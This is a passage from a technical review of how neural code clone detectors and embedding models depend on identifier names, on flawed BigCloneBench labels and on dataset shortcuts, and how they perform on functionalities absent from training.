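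Real models can show a similar contrast. Sun and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, on fixed embeddings to predict which kinds of algorithm a contest program used, such as dynamic programming. Probes on Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-Embed-8B both reached an average F1 of about 0.45. They then used cosine similarity to search for solutions to the same problem in other programming languages. At least one appeared in the top ten results for 94% of queries with Qwen3-0.6B, but for only 14% with Llama-Embed-8B.

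The two tasks require somewhat different information. Many problems call for dynamic programming, so a model could represent the kind of algorithm well without representing which problem the program solves. Still, the probe scores did not predict how differently the two models would perform in search. A clone detector that trains a classifier on top of an embedding may use information that a cosine search ignores. The four-way test should therefore use the same score as the application.

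### Unusual names and useful names

A drop in performance after renaming does not by itself prove that a model has learned a shortcut. Real code rarely contains names like `qzv`, so the model may do badly because the input is unlike its training data. Names are also evidence about what code does.

Inoue's results suggest that unusual names need not do much harm. Inoue asked six language models whether pairs of Java methods were clones, using 2,194 pairs that the dataset's creators had labelled by running tests across both methods and having experts review them. When placeholders replaced all the names defined in the methods, F1 stayed the same or rose for five of the six models. GPT-4.1, for example, rose from 0.86 to 0.88, while only Gemma-3 did worse, falling from 0.81 to 0.75. This is weaker evidence about embedding models, because the six models gave yes-or-no answers. The matching placeholders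 may also have made clones easier to recognise.

A directional test addresses the problem of unusual input more directly, by checking whether errors move towards what a false name suggests. Give A the names `read_file` and `path`, and call the result A′. Then compare its scores with two wrong descriptions, "reads a file" (d) and "sorts users" (u). With s for the similarity score, the directional effect is

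$$D=\big[s(A',d)-s(A,d)\big]-\big[s(A',u)-s(A,u)\big]$$

If the new names only make the code look strange, "reads a file" should gain about as much as "sorts users", so D should average about zero over many programs. If the model follows the names, D should be positive. Shen and colleagues made comparisons of this kind in Face/Off, their renaming framework, and found that models' answers shifted towards the meaning of the false names.

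Inoue's data allow a similar check with real names. Inoue started with methods that used placeholders throughout, restored only the method names, and recorded which verdicts changed. The table shows the results for the pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged correctly with placeholders. Name overlap is the number of words that the two method names share, divided by the number of distinct words across the two names.

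| Pair | Verdict with method names | Number of pairs | Mean name overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | Still right | 1,142 | 0.48 |
| Clone | Now wrong | 41 | 0.33 |
| Non-clone | Still right | 583 | 0.27 |
| Non-clone | Now wrong | 94 | 0.34 |

Clones that the model now missed had less similar names than those it still recognised, and non-clones that it now accepted had more similar names than those it still rejected. Both differences are expected of a model that relies on names, and Phi-4, a smaller model from Microsoft, showed the same pattern. One comparison doesn't fit, because among clones that GPT-4.1 had missed with placeholders, those it now recognised had less similar names than those it still missed (0.28 against 0.35). Only the method names changed between the two conditions, so they must have caused the new verdicts. The link with name similarity is less certain, because non-clones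 with similar names may also do more similar things.

Restoring the method names also corrected 76 verdicts that had been wrong. In all, 211 verdicts changed, nearly one in ten, yet F1 only fell from 0.88 to 0.86 because many of the changes cancelled out. *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?* (2024) avoids this cancellation by averaging the absolute change in a model's correctness:

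$$\text{AME}=\mathbb{E}\,\big|\,\text{correctness after the edit}-\text{correctness before it}\,\big|$$

The average mutation effect (AME) for Inoue's results would be 211/2,194, or about 0.10. AME uses the absolute value, which discards the direction of each change, so it cannot replace a directional test.

The directional test does not answer the other half of the objection, that a model that follows a name may be using the best evidence it has. To answer that, researchers need code whose body fully determines what it computes. A meets this condition, so calling it `read_file` gives no good reason to change the verdict. False names do not always mislead models in such cases. When Shen and colleagues asked models for the type of a variable that the surrounding code already determined, changing the variable's name changed accuracy by at most 3.2 percentage points, and not in a consistent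 direction.

### Deleting what two programs share

*Measuring model alignment for code clone detection using causal interpretation* (Abid, Cai and Jiang, 2025) measures the effect of single mutations on four clone detectors. It uses the Neyman–Rubin causal model, which defines the effect of a treatment as the difference between the outcome with it and the outcome without it. A researcher can observe both outcomes for a clone detector by submitting the same pair of programs before and after a mutation, whereas a doctor can't observe both for the same patient.

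In the study, human annotators decided which of 280 pairs of Java methods were clones and marked the code that made the two methods alike or different, separating core features from minor ones. The researchers then deleted marked code while keeping the syntax valid. If a detector classifies two methods as clones because of the code they share, deleting that code should change its output to "not clones".

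Abid (2024) gave these figures in *Unveiling the Code Model Enigma*, a talk about the work. The last column is the average share of correct "clone" verdicts that changed after the deletions.

| Model | Published F1 | F1 Abid observed | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 94.0% | 71.1% | 4.4% |
| CodeT5 | 97.2% | 65.9% | 49.1% |
| CodeGraph4CCDetector | 96.6% | 53.8% | 53.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | – | 89.0% |

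Of the three models with F1 figures, CodeBERT had the highest observed score, but its verdicts almost never depended on the code that people considered shared. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the least accurate of all four models, responded as the annotators would expect nearly nine times out of ten. Accuracy alone would therefore have been misleading about how the models reached their answers.

The figures do not show what CodeBERT relied on instead. It could have been names, other code that remained after the deletions, or a general tendency to answer "clone". A high rate of change is also ambiguous. Deletion alters what a program does and can leave very odd code, so a model might reject the pair just because one method looks broken. Some of GPT-3.5 Turbo's changes may have been chance, since its predictions overlapped by only 0.75 across two runs on the same pairs, where 1 means identical. The other three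 models gave the same answers both times. Renaming identifiers instead of deleting code would let the same design measure the effect of names more cleanly.

Abid (2024), in *Why P not Q?*, analyzed CodeBERT with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each part of an input contributes to a prediction by comparing predictions with and without that part. Method headers had the largest average impact on CodeBERT's true predictions for Java pairs, and return statements had the largest for Python pairs. A Java header contains the method's name but also its parameters and their types, so the Java result is consistent with reliance on names but doesn't isolate the effect of the name.

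## BigCloneBench and the detector that reads only names

Many claims that neural networks can recognise semantic clones rest on one Java dataset, BigCloneBench. *StoneDetector*, a paper about a clone detector, still called it the "state-of-the-art clone detection benchmark" in August 2025. The dataset has two serious faults as a test of semantic clone detection. Methods with the same functionality tend to share vocabulary that other methods lack, so a detector can do well just by noting which words appear. And most of its clone labels do not mean that two methods do the same job. Both faults follow from how its creators built it.

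### From single methods to millions of pairs

Svajlenko, Islam and colleagues (2014), in *Towards a Big Data Curated Benchmark of Inter-Project Code Clones*, wanted a benchmark that did not depend on existing clone detectors. Earlier benchmarks contained only clones that some tool had already found, which gave those tools an unfair advantage. The researchers started from IJaDataset, a collection of 25,000 open-source Java projects with 24 million methods. That is far too many to read, so they worked on one functionality at a time, such as copying a file or sorting a list by bubble sort:

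1. They chose a functionality that many Java projects need, and looked up the common ways to implement it in documentation and on forums.
2. They wrote a specification of the minimum that a method must do. For bubble sort, it was to implement bubble sort for a linear data structure.
3. They collected a few sample methods that do this and nothing else.
4. They wrote a search, made of keywords and code patterns that such methods usually contain, and ran it over the whole collection.
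5. A judge read each method that the search found, and accepted it if it met the specification.
6. The researchers then labelled every pair of accepted or sample methods a clone, and every pair of one sample and one rejected method a non-clone.

The judge never compared two methods. With s samples, p accepted methods and r rejected ones, the last step produces

$$\frac{(s+p)(s+p-1)}{2}\ \text{clone pairs}\qquad\text{and}\qquad s\,r\ \text{non-clone pairs.}$$

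Bubble sort had 14 samples, 163 accepted methods and 388 rejected ones, which gives 15,576 clone pairs and 5,432 non-clone pairs. Copying a file had 6 samples, 3,084 accepted methods and 34,018 rejected ones, which gives 4,772,505 clone pairs and 204,108 non-clone pairs. File copying alone accounted for 77% of the clone pairs in the first version of the dataset, which covered ten functionalities. If the judge wrongly accepted a single file-copying method, 3,089 pairs would be mislabeled.

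The three judges probably made some mistakes. They spent 216 hours on 59,688 methods, about 13 seconds on each, and at first only one judge worked on each functionality. Svajlenko and colleagues recognised the risk and were adding two more judges when they published.

Svajlenko and Roy (2015), in *Evaluating Clone Detection Tools with BigCloneBench*, used an expanded version of the benchmark with 43 functionalities. Without very short methods and very long files, it had 7.9 million clone pairs. Since there is no agreed boundary between Type 3 and Type 4, they graded the pairs outside Types 1 and 2 by the share of lines or tokens the two methods have in common.

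| Grade | Clone pairs |
|---|---|
| Type 1 | 35,787 |
| Type 2 | 4,573 |
| 90% to just under 100% shared | 4,156 |
| 70–90% shared | 14,997 |
| 50–70% shared | 79,756 |
| Under 50% shared | 7,729,291 |

The lowest similarity band holds 98% of the pairs, which is the main reason researchers treat BigCloneBench as a dataset of semantic clones. But its creators replaced every identifier with the same placeholder before measuring similarity, so the bands reflect only syntax. Two methods in the lowest band, supposedly the hardest, can still use many of the same names.

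### How the search ties names to labels

Each search joined keywords that should occur together with "and", and joined alternative implementations with "or". An invented search of this kind for file copying might look like this:

```text
(FileInputStream AND FileOutputStream)
OR (FileChannel AND transferTo)
```

A method that copies a file in a way the search doesn't cover never reaches the judge, so it can't appear in a clone pair. Svajlenko and colleagues acknowledged they had probably missed some implementations, because they searched only for the most popular ones. When the dataset is used to test a conventional tool, this is just a gap in coverage. It matters more when a model trains on the pairs, because every accepted method contains words or patterns from the search, and the model can learn those instead of what the methods do.

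The search only partly explains why these methods share names. For bubble sort, the researchers searched for the step that moves an array element, `arr[j] = arr[j+1]`, and allowed any names in it, because the word "sort" returned too many irrelevant methods. The methods they found still tend to use `i`, `j` and `temp`, because programmers usually write bubble sort that way. Java's standard library is another source of shared names. Programmers usually compute an MD5 digest by calling `MessageDigest`, a class they can't rename as freely as a local variable.

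Yu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing and Improving an Evaluation Dataset for Detecting Semantic Code Clones*, measured the result. For each of the ten original functionalities, they listed the 20 names that appear in the most methods. These are some of them:

| Functionality | Some of its 20 most frequent names |
|---|---|
| Copy a file | `FileInputStream`, `FileOutputStream`, `FileChannel`, `copy`, `write`, `close` |
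| Decompress a ZIP file | `ZipArchiveEntry`, `getNextEntry`, `FileOutputStream`, `copy`, `write`, `close` |
| Secure hash (MD5) | `MessageDigest`, `digest`, `getBytes`, `md5`, `hash`, `password` |
| Bubble sort | `i`, `j`, `temp`, `swapped`, `bubbleSort`, `length` |

They then compared each pair of lists using the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of names in both lists divided by the number of distinct names across them. The average was 0.038, which corresponds to sharing only one or two of 20 names, and 25 of the 45 pairs share none. The clearest exception is copying a file and decompressing a ZIP file, which share 13 names and have a coefficient of 0.48.

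For comparison, Yu and colleagues used OJClone, which comes from POJ-104, a collection of C programs that students wrote to solve 104 programming problems. They took the first 15 problems, with 500 solutions each, and counted two programs as clones if both solved the same problem. The average overlap between problems was 0.469, or about 13 shared names out of 20. Students tend to call a loop variable `i` whatever the problem is, so names are much less useful for identifying which problem a program solves.

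### A detector without order or structure

To find out how far vocabulary alone would go, Yu and colleagues built a deliberately bad clone detector, Linear-Model.

Linear-Model first parses a method into a syntax tree and collects the labels of the tree's nodes. It discards duplicates and ignores order, which leaves a set T. Each label t in the set has a vector e. The model multiplies these vectors by one learned matrix and keeps the largest value in each of 100 positions, so the k-th number in the method's embedding is

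$$v_k=\max_{t\in T}\,(w_k\cdot e_t+b_k)$$

Training adjusts the matrix to bring the cosine similarity of two embeddings close to 1 for clones and −1 for non-clones. The model has no hidden layer and no information about how the parts of the code are nested.

Linear-Model uses slightly more than names, although Yu and colleagues describe it as using only names. The set also includes labels such as `ForStatement` and `IfStatement`, which show that a method contains a loop and a condition, but not whether the condition is inside the loop. The functions A and C from the opening example use the same names and the same kinds of statement, so their sets are identical except for the changed number. If the parser left out numbers, Linear-Model would have to give the pair a score of 1 regardless of its training.

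They compared it with three neural networks that do use structure. ASTNN splits the syntax tree into statements and reads them in sequence, TBCCD applies convolutions to the tree, and FA adds edges to the tree and processes the resulting graph. These are the F1 scores:

| Detector | BigCloneBench | OJClone |
|---|---|---|
| ASTNN | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| TBCCD | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| FA | 0.96 | Java only |
| Linear-Model | 0.93 | 0.70 |

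On BigCloneBench, Linear-Model ties ASTNN and comes within 0.03 of the best network. A high score there is therefore no evidence that a network has learned more than vocabulary, although it may have. On OJClone the gap is nearly 0.3, so structure, or at least something that Linear-Model can't represent, clearly helps.

Yu and colleagues followed earlier work and split the methods at random between training and test data, so all ten functionalities could appear in both. This made the task easier because the model only had to recognise vocabulary from the training data.

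They also tried a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, on the two methods joined into a single text. It scored 0.75 on BigCloneBench and 0.11 on OJClone. The first result is surprisingly good, because joining the texts makes it hard to tell which words came from which method. It may be due to the large number of BigCloneBench clones that copy files. A joined text with many words about files is then likely to be a clone pair, so the classifier could label it correctly without comparing the two methods.

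### Two sets of non-clones

Like several earlier studies, Yu and colleagues took 9,134 methods and paired them with each other, so their non-clones include more than the dataset's original non-clone pairs. Their test set has 913 methods, which make 416,328 pairs. About 13.7% of these are clones, leaving roughly 359,000 non-clones. The first version of BigCloneBench has only 258,574 non-clone pairs, so at least 100,000 of the test set's non-clones must be pairs that simply lack a clone label.

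Most of these non-clones pair methods with different functionalities, whose vocabularies are very different. The original non-clones would probably be harder for Linear-Model, because the rejected methods came from the same searches as the accepted ones and often contain the same keywords. For example, the file-copying search found 34,018 methods that did not copy a file by the judge's standard, and many of them presumably opened and closed files. Yu and colleagues did not report Linear-Model's results on the original non-clones alone.

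A worse problem is that every original non-clone pair includes a sample method, while clone pairs seldom do. The first version has only 42 samples. The creators' published counts imply that a detector that labelled pairs containing a sample as non-clones, and all others as clones, would get all 258,574 non-clones right and miss only 28,707 of the 6,164,953 clones. Its accuracy would be 99.6% and its Matthews correlation coefficient about 0.95. It would only need to recognise those 42 methods, not understand code. None of the experiments here shows that a network learned this rule, but one could if the same samples appeared in training and testing.

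| | Original labels, first version | Pairs used by Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Typical non-clone | A sample and a rejected method | Methods with different functionalities |
| Share of pairs that are clones | 96% | 13.7% |
| F1 from calling every pair a clone | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| Shortcut available | Recognising the samples | Recognising each functionality's vocabulary |

An F1 of 0.93 is therefore much better than the trivial answer in one set-up and worse in the other. Results reported "on BigCloneBench" are comparable only if the studies used the same pairs.

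### Hiding the names

Yu and colleagues next made AbsBigCloneBench, a version of BigCloneBench in which they replaced type, variable and method names with abstract ones. They kept operators, basic types, member variables and library calls. The average overlap of frequent names between functionalities rose from 0.038 to 0.484, about the same as in OJClone.

They trained and tested every detector on each version, and also trained on one and tested on the other. The F1 scores were:

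| Detector | Original names throughout | Abstract names throughout | Trained on original, tested on abstract | Trained on abstract, tested on original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTNN | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| TBCCD | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| FA | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Linear-Model | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

(One figure is doubtful. The paper gives ASTNN a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.82 with abstract names throughout, which would make its F1 0.88 rather than 0.93.)

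TBCCD and FA did almost as well when they were trained and tested without the original names. But when the networks were trained on ordinary code and tested on code with abstract names, the scores of all three fell by between 0.16 and 0.28. They had apparently relied on names because names were available, and had not learned other features well enough to do without them. Yu and colleagues suggest that names let training converge quickly, leaving little pressure to learn anything else. Training a model to predict method names or missing tokens creates the same incentive.

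The networks had not been trained on the abstract names, which could explain some of the loss. But they lost only about 0.02 in the reverse test, which also gave them unfamiliar names. The difference between the two tests is the study's best evidence that the networks had learned to depend on names. It also suggests that training on renamed code could reduce the dependence, at least for the same ten functionalities.

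Replacing the names with abstract ones lowered both the networks' precision and their recall. TBCCD's precision fell from 0.94 to 0.63 and its recall from 0.95 to 0.72. The networks had probably also learned particular words that mark particular functionalities, and they missed real matches when those words disappeared. If they had only learned to match any names that two methods share, abstract names should have made unrelated methods look alike, lowering precision but not recall.

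Linear-Model's score of 0.83 with abstract names also raises doubts about AbsBigCloneBench itself. The score is 0.10 lower than before, but the trivial answer would get only 0.24. A detector that ignores order and structure can still do fairly well, most likely because the library calls remain. A method that calls `digest` is probably computing a hash, whatever its variables are called. Using this information is reasonable, since the call performs much of the method's computation. But because the networks could use it too, their high scores with abstract names don't show that they followed a method's logic.

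A harsher test removed every leaf of the syntax tree, including the library calls. FA then scored 0.77, ASTNN 0.73 and TBCCD 0.66. The paper reports 0.44 for Linear-Model, although its reported precision and recall would give 0.31. The structure of the code alone is therefore useful, but it accounts for much less than the usual scores suggest. Yu and colleagues give this test little weight because so much of a program's meaning is in the leaves. For example, A and C would be identical without their operators and numbers.

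From these results they derived three checks for any clone dataset. Abstracting the names should leave the ranking of the detectors roughly unchanged. A detector trained on the original names should do about as well on abstract ones. A name-only detector should do worse than the others once the names are abstract. BigCloneBench fails the second check badly. But that check tests the trained models as much as the dataset, because a dataset passes only if models trained on it don't learn to rely on names.

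Yu and colleagues object to treating a score as evidence that a detector recognises function when names alone can produce that score. They do not argue that clones should have different names.

### What the clone labels mean

All these experiments rely on the clone labels being correct. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul checked the labels in the study that the opening section cited for its definition of functional similarity and its 406 hand-judged pairs. They first posted it in May 2025, and a journal accepted the current version in 2026.

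The trouble starts with the specification, which states only the minimum a method must do. Suppose one method downloads a web page to see whether a server is running, and another downloads a price list, parses it and updates a database. A judge would rightly accept both under a specification for downloading from the web. The dataset then labels them clones because they share that step, although few programmers would say they do the same job.

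Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul sampled pairs from the lowest similarity band and judged whether the two methods in each pair had the same main purpose. They estimated that 93.9% of the eligible pairs in that band have the wrong label, with a 95% confidence interval from 91.5% to 96.2%. If every pair on which they disagreed with each other counts as a clone, the estimate is still 84.4%.

Their earlier workshop paper, *BigCloneBench considered harmful for machine learning* (2022), found that 86% of the pairs in a smaller check were false positives, and called for an end to using the dataset as ground truth for learning code similarity. The two judges of the later audit were therefore already committed to a view, so ratings by other people would be useful. Bias is unlikely to explain the whole result, though, because even the most generous count of disputed pairs leaves more than five in six labels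 wrong.

The estimate depends on requiring both methods in a pair to have the same main purpose. Someone looking for examples of how to download a file in Java might find both methods described above useful, and by that standard the label is fine. But that standard is looser than functional similarity as clone researchers usually define it, and much looser than functional equivalence.

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul present BigCloneBench as a tool for measuring the recall of clone detectors and consider its use as ground truth for machine learning a misuse. However, Svajlenko and colleagues themselves described it as "ideal for evaluating semantic clone detectors", which gave later researchers some encouragement. The original use is less affected by errors in the lowest similarity band, because Svajlenko and Roy reported the recall of conventional tools separately for each band. A neural network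 trained on all the pairs, however, learns mostly from the lowest band.

If the 93.9% applies to that whole band and every label in the other bands is right, a detector that matched Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul's judgments on every pair would accept only about 8% of the dataset's 7.9 million clones, and the benchmark would count the rest as misses. They calculate that a detector that labeled every pair a clone would get an F1 of 0.984. They estimate that problems of this kind affect 128 of the 179 papers they examined.

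The audit changes what Linear-Model's success means. With the pairs that Yu and colleagues used, the task is close to deciding whether two methods belong to the same one of ten topics, so it isn't surprising that vocabulary is enough. The networks trained on abstract names could likewise do the task by recognising the topic, even without the programmer's names. That is a real ability, but it is different from telling whether two methods do the same job.

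### Could contest datasets have the same problem?

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul also compared seven embedding models on BigCloneBench and six other datasets. One model's best threshold was far lower for BigCloneBench than for a set of contest programs. At that threshold, a detector accepts pairs that the model scores as only slightly similar. We would expect this if most of the labelled clones have little in common beyond a single step.

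The same model's near-perfect result on the contest programs and the scores of 0.98 and 0.99 on OJClone look much more encouraging, but there may be another shortcut. The labels are better, because two programs that solve the same problem do have the same main purpose. However, all solutions to a problem also have to read the same input and print the same output. If a problem requires programs to sometimes print "Invalid date", nearly every solution will contain that text, and hardly any solution to another problem will. An unusual constant, or a particular sequence of calls that read two numbers and then a grid, could identify a problem in the same way. Renaming the variables doesn't remove any of these clues.

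No experiment described here tests this directly, but two results are relevant. The first is Linear-Model's F1 of 0.70 on OJClone. Yu and colleagues treat this as a failure, and it is far below 0.98, but it is also far above the score of about 0.13 from calling every pair a clone, since only 6.7% of the pairs are clones. Linear-Model has no access to order or structure, and the most frequent names overlap heavily between problems, so it must have used rarer names, library calls, types of statement or perhaps literal values. Yu and colleagues did not remove these one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

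The second result comes from the pairs of C and Rust programs that Hejlek and colleagues collected. Without the user-chosen names, plain word matching still had an MRR of about 0.16 on these pairs, compared with about 0.03 for random ranking. The two languages have different libraries and many different keywords, so the remaining matches plausibly come from shared text strings and numbers. Still, 0.16 is a poor score, and the fine-tuned model in the same study reached 0.77 without the names. Shared strings and numbers can't easily explain the whole difference.

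Researchers could test this much as they tested names, by replacing every string and unusual number with a neutral value and measuring how far the scores fall, both with and without retraining. They could also train a detector on nothing but literals and input calls, as Yu and colleagues did with vocabulary, to see how much of the dataset it can solve from those clues alone. The most useful change would be to add non-clone pairs made of solutions to different problems that share an input format and output text. This should be possible because many contest problems ask for "YES" or "NO" after reading a list of numbers. A model that relied on format instead of function would wrongly accept these pairs as clones.

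Even then, two solutions to different problems usually differ in many ways besides format. OJClone has no pairs like A and C, where one program is a faulty version of the other and the pair is labelled a non-clone for that reason. A detector could score 0.99 on OJClone by recognising which problem a program is meant to solve, without being able to tell whether the program solves it.

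## Clone detection on functionalities absent from training

A clone detector can recognise which problem a program is meant to solve only if its training data included that problem. Suppose the training data covers three tasks: sorting an array, finding a greatest common divisor and testing for a palindrome. A model could learn one pattern per task, match every program to the closest pattern, and label two programs clones whenever they match the same one. Researchers usually split such data at random, so the test programs are new but their tasks are not. This model could therefore classify every test pair correctly without learning to compare programs. Given a recursive program and a loop-based one that both compute Fibonacci numbers, it might match the first to the divisor task and the second to sorting, and so reject the pair.

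A split by functionality tests for this. It withholds every program for some tasks from training, and tests the detector only on those tasks.

### Fifteen problems at a time

In *Can Neural Clone Detection Generalize to Unseen Functionalities?* (2021), Liu, Lin and colleagues divided OJClone's 104 problems into seven groups of 14 or 15, trained a detector on 30,000 pairs from one group, and tested it on each of the seven. The detectors ASTNN and TBCCD both averaged an F1 of 0.96 when the training and test problems were the same, but only 0.42 and 0.48 respectively when the problems were different.

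The detectors scored higher than the roughly 0.13 they would get by calling every pair a clone, so some of what they learned carried over to new problems, but most of their apparent skill did not. Liu and colleagues concluded that the models were probably classifying programs rather than detecting clones.

They then looked for the causes and found that variety in the training data made a clear difference. With the number of training pairs fixed, drawing them from 89 problems instead of 15 raised ASTNN from 0.44 to 0.61 and TBCCD from 0.48 to 0.63, though most of the gain came by 45 problems. Adding a component that matched similar statements in the two programs didn't help.

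Vocabulary also affected the results. ASTNN's vocabulary contains only the 3,000 most frequent tokens in its training data, and it replaces all others with a single "unknown" marker. On new problems, this affected 13.7% of tokens. When Liu and colleagues kept only the 40% of programs with the fewest unknown tokens, F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.51, though those programs may also have been simpler. TBCCD avoids unknown tokens by building each token's vector from its letters, so a new name gets a vector close to those of names with similar spelling. Letter i of k is weighted by (k − i + 1)/k, which gives weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3 for `sum`. Without these letter-based vectors, TBCCD's score on new problems fell from 0.48 to 0.31. Its creators had found that they made little difference with random splits, where the same words recur.

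The detectors did worse when more of the tokens were unknown, which suggests that names had been useful to them. But unknown tokens can also include library functions and other words that the programmer did not choose. These vocabulary results are the study's only evidence about names, and they don't show that names misled the detectors.

### CodeBERT on the rest of BigCloneBench

Pre-training on large amounts of code might have helped ASTNN and TBCCD, but neither model had it. In *Generalizability of Code Clone Detection on CodeBERT*, Sonnekalb, Gruner and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CodeBERT on the usual subset of BigCloneBench and tested it on other parts of the dataset.

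| Test pairs | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test set | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| New methods, some with known functionalities | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| New functionalities | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.49 |

More than half of the drop already appears in the middle row, so new functionalities don't fully explain it. The high precision is also less impressive than it looks, because about 97% of the pairs in the full dataset are labelled clones. If the filtered sets are similar, random guesses would also have a precision of about 0.97. Sonnekalb and colleagues could recover the functionality of only about 60% of the training pairs, so some "new" functionalities may have been in the training data.

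### Six models in 2025

In *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality*, Kitsios, Sovrano and colleagues (2025) reviewed nine leading neural detectors and found that their developers had tested all of them on functionalities from the training data. In practice, a detector must often handle functionalities that were not in its training data. Microsoft, for example, has used clone detection to look for copies of newly discovered vulnerable code, which no training set could have covered.

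The study tested three task-specific models and three generative language models. The task-specific models were CodeBERT, ASTNN and CodeGrid, which arranges tokens in a grid that preserves the code's layout and processes the grid like an image. The generative models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and a version of Qwen trained on output from DeepSeek-R1.

File copying made up 60% of the BigCloneBench subset that earlier studies had used, so Kitsios and colleagues drew a new sample of 100 clone pairs and 100 non-clone pairs from each of 23 functionalities. With a random split, the three task-specific detectors still scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on this sample, so the resampling did not cause the later drops in score. But it did not correct any labels. To check that their findings did not depend on BigCloneBench's loose definition of a clone, they repeated the experiments on OJClone.

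They tested the task-specific detectors in three ways. They withheld one functionality at a time from training and averaged the 23 results. They also trained on BigCloneBench and tested on SemanticCloneBench, a set of Stack Overflow answers in which two answers to the same question count as clones, and then did the reverse.

They ran every test again with a contrastive classifier in place of each detector's final layer. For a pair of programs whose vectors are a distance d apart, with y = 1 for clones and y = 0 for non-clones, its loss is proportional to

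$$y\,d^2+(1-y)\,\big[\max(0,\,m-d)\big]^2$$

The margin m was 0.5, so training pushes non-clones apart only until their distance reaches 0.5, while it always pulls clones closer together. At a distance of 0.2, a clone pair adds 0.04 to the loss and a non-clone pair adds 0.09. This loss treats each pair separately, whereas InfoNCE compares the candidates in a batch with one another. After training, the detector accepts pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5. A learned distance is meant to carry over to new functionalities better than a classifier fitted to the old ones. But as with InfoNCE, matching on names will lower the loss if clones in the training data share them.

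| Detector | Test | F1 | Accuracy | F1, contrastive | Accuracy, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | One functionality withheld | 0.86 | 82% | 0.86 | 83% |
| CodeBERT | BigCloneBench to Stack Overflow | 0.66 | 50% | 0.84 | 85% |
| CodeBERT | Stack Overflow to BigCloneBench | 0.63 | 51% | 0.68 | 67% |
| ASTNN | One functionality withheld | 0.77 | 71% | 0.74 | 71% |
| ASTNN | BigCloneBench to Stack Overflow | 0.65 | 49% | 0.71 | 62% |
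| ASTNN | Stack Overflow to BigCloneBench | 0.43 | 51% | 0.68 | 58% |
| CodeGrid | One functionality withheld | 0.67 | 56% | 0.76 | 70% |
| CodeGrid | BigCloneBench to Stack Overflow | 0.64 | 51% | 0.64 | 51% |
| CodeGrid | Stack Overflow to BigCloneBench | 0.50 | 52% | 0.67 | 64% |

The published F1 scores on known functionalities were 0.95 for CodeBERT, 0.94 for ASTNN and 0.98 for CodeGrid. Kitsios and colleagues report that on functionalities absent from training, F1 fell by up to 48%, and by 31% on average across all nine tests. These percentages are points on a 100-point scale. The largest fall in their table is 51 points, for ASTNN, not 48.

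The detectors look worse when measured by accuracy than by F1. Half of the pairs in these tests are clones, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%, and calling every pair a clone gives an F1 of 0.67. An F1 of 0.65 therefore doesn't show that a detector can tell clones from non-clones. Without the contrastive classifier, all three detectors had an accuracy of about 50% whenever the dataset changed.

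CodeBERT did much better when only one functionality was missing from training. This may be real generalisation, or CodeBERT may have learned to reject any pair that contains one of BigCloneBench's sample methods. That shortcut would still work on an unseen functionality if the sample methods look alike across functionalities, but it would be useless on Stack Overflow, where CodeBERT's accuracy was 50%.

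The contrastive classifier raised F1 by 9 points on average and by up to 26. The largest gain, for ASTNN, seems to come mostly from a change in how often it labeled pairs as clones, since its accuracy rose only from 51% to 58%. CodeBERT's rise from 50% to 85% on Stack Overflow is far more convincing.

ASTNN's F1 fell slightly in the test that withheld one functionality, but the change was not statistically significant. Kitsios and colleagues examined 37 pairs of file-copying methods that are labelled as clones in the dataset and that only the contrastive version had rejected. By Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul's stricter definition, 33 of these pairs were not clones. In one pair, for example, one method only copied a file, while the other also imported a security certificate. So at least for file copying, some of the apparent errors were more accurate than the labels.

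On OJClone, the contrastive classifier raised F1 in five of six experiments. Even with this classifier, detectors trained on the Stack Overflow pairs and tested on OJClone reached an F1 of at most 0.37.

### Examples in a prompt

Kitsios and colleagues tested the language models without training them. They gave each model one clone pair and one non-clone pair as examples in its prompt, then asked about a new pair. They counted a functionality as unseen if the examples came from other functionalities, even though the models' pre-training data probably included code for it.

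Contrastive prompting uses two examples with a program in common. With the functions from the opening section, the clone example could be A and B, and the non-clone example A and some unrelated function. The model can then compare what makes one partner match A and the other not. Using C as the non-match would be a harder version, since C looks almost the same as A. These are the F1 scores on 404 pairs from BigCloneBench:

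| Model | Examples with the same functionality | Examples with other functionalities | Other functionalities, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 version of Qwen | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Changing the functionality of the examples in the prompt lowered scores by up to 5 points, and by 3 on average. Contrastive prompting raised them by about as much, and the gains for Llama and GPT-4o were statistically significant. Kitsios and colleagues conclude that language models generalise better than task-specific detectors. This is plausible, but the test for language models changed only two examples in a prompt, while the test for detectors removed all training on a functionality. The language models also started from much lower scores.

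The same models scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on OJClone with either prompt. Much of their difficulty on BigCloneBench may therefore come from its labels, although they may also have memorised solutions to the OJClone problems.

### Cross-dataset results from 2026

The problem persists in newer tests. Heinze (2026), in *Zero-shot Evaluation of Deep Learning for Java Code Clone Detection*, trained five detectors, including CodeBERT, UniXcoder and CodeT5, on BigCloneBench and tested them on four other Java datasets. F1 fell by about 41 points on average. The best result was CodeBERT's 0.76 on FEMPD, the 2,194 pairs that Inoue also used. But 61% of those pairs are clones, so labelling every pair a clone would also score 0.76.

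Roy, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Model for Cross-Domain Clone Detection via Model Merging*, found that UniXcoder trained on BigCloneBench scored 0.94 on that dataset but 0.27 on pairs of Java and Python contest programs. A version trained on the contest pairs scored 0.92 on them and 0.26 on BigCloneBench. A version trained on both datasets scored well on each, but only 0.15 on GPTCloneBench, a set of clones written by a language model.

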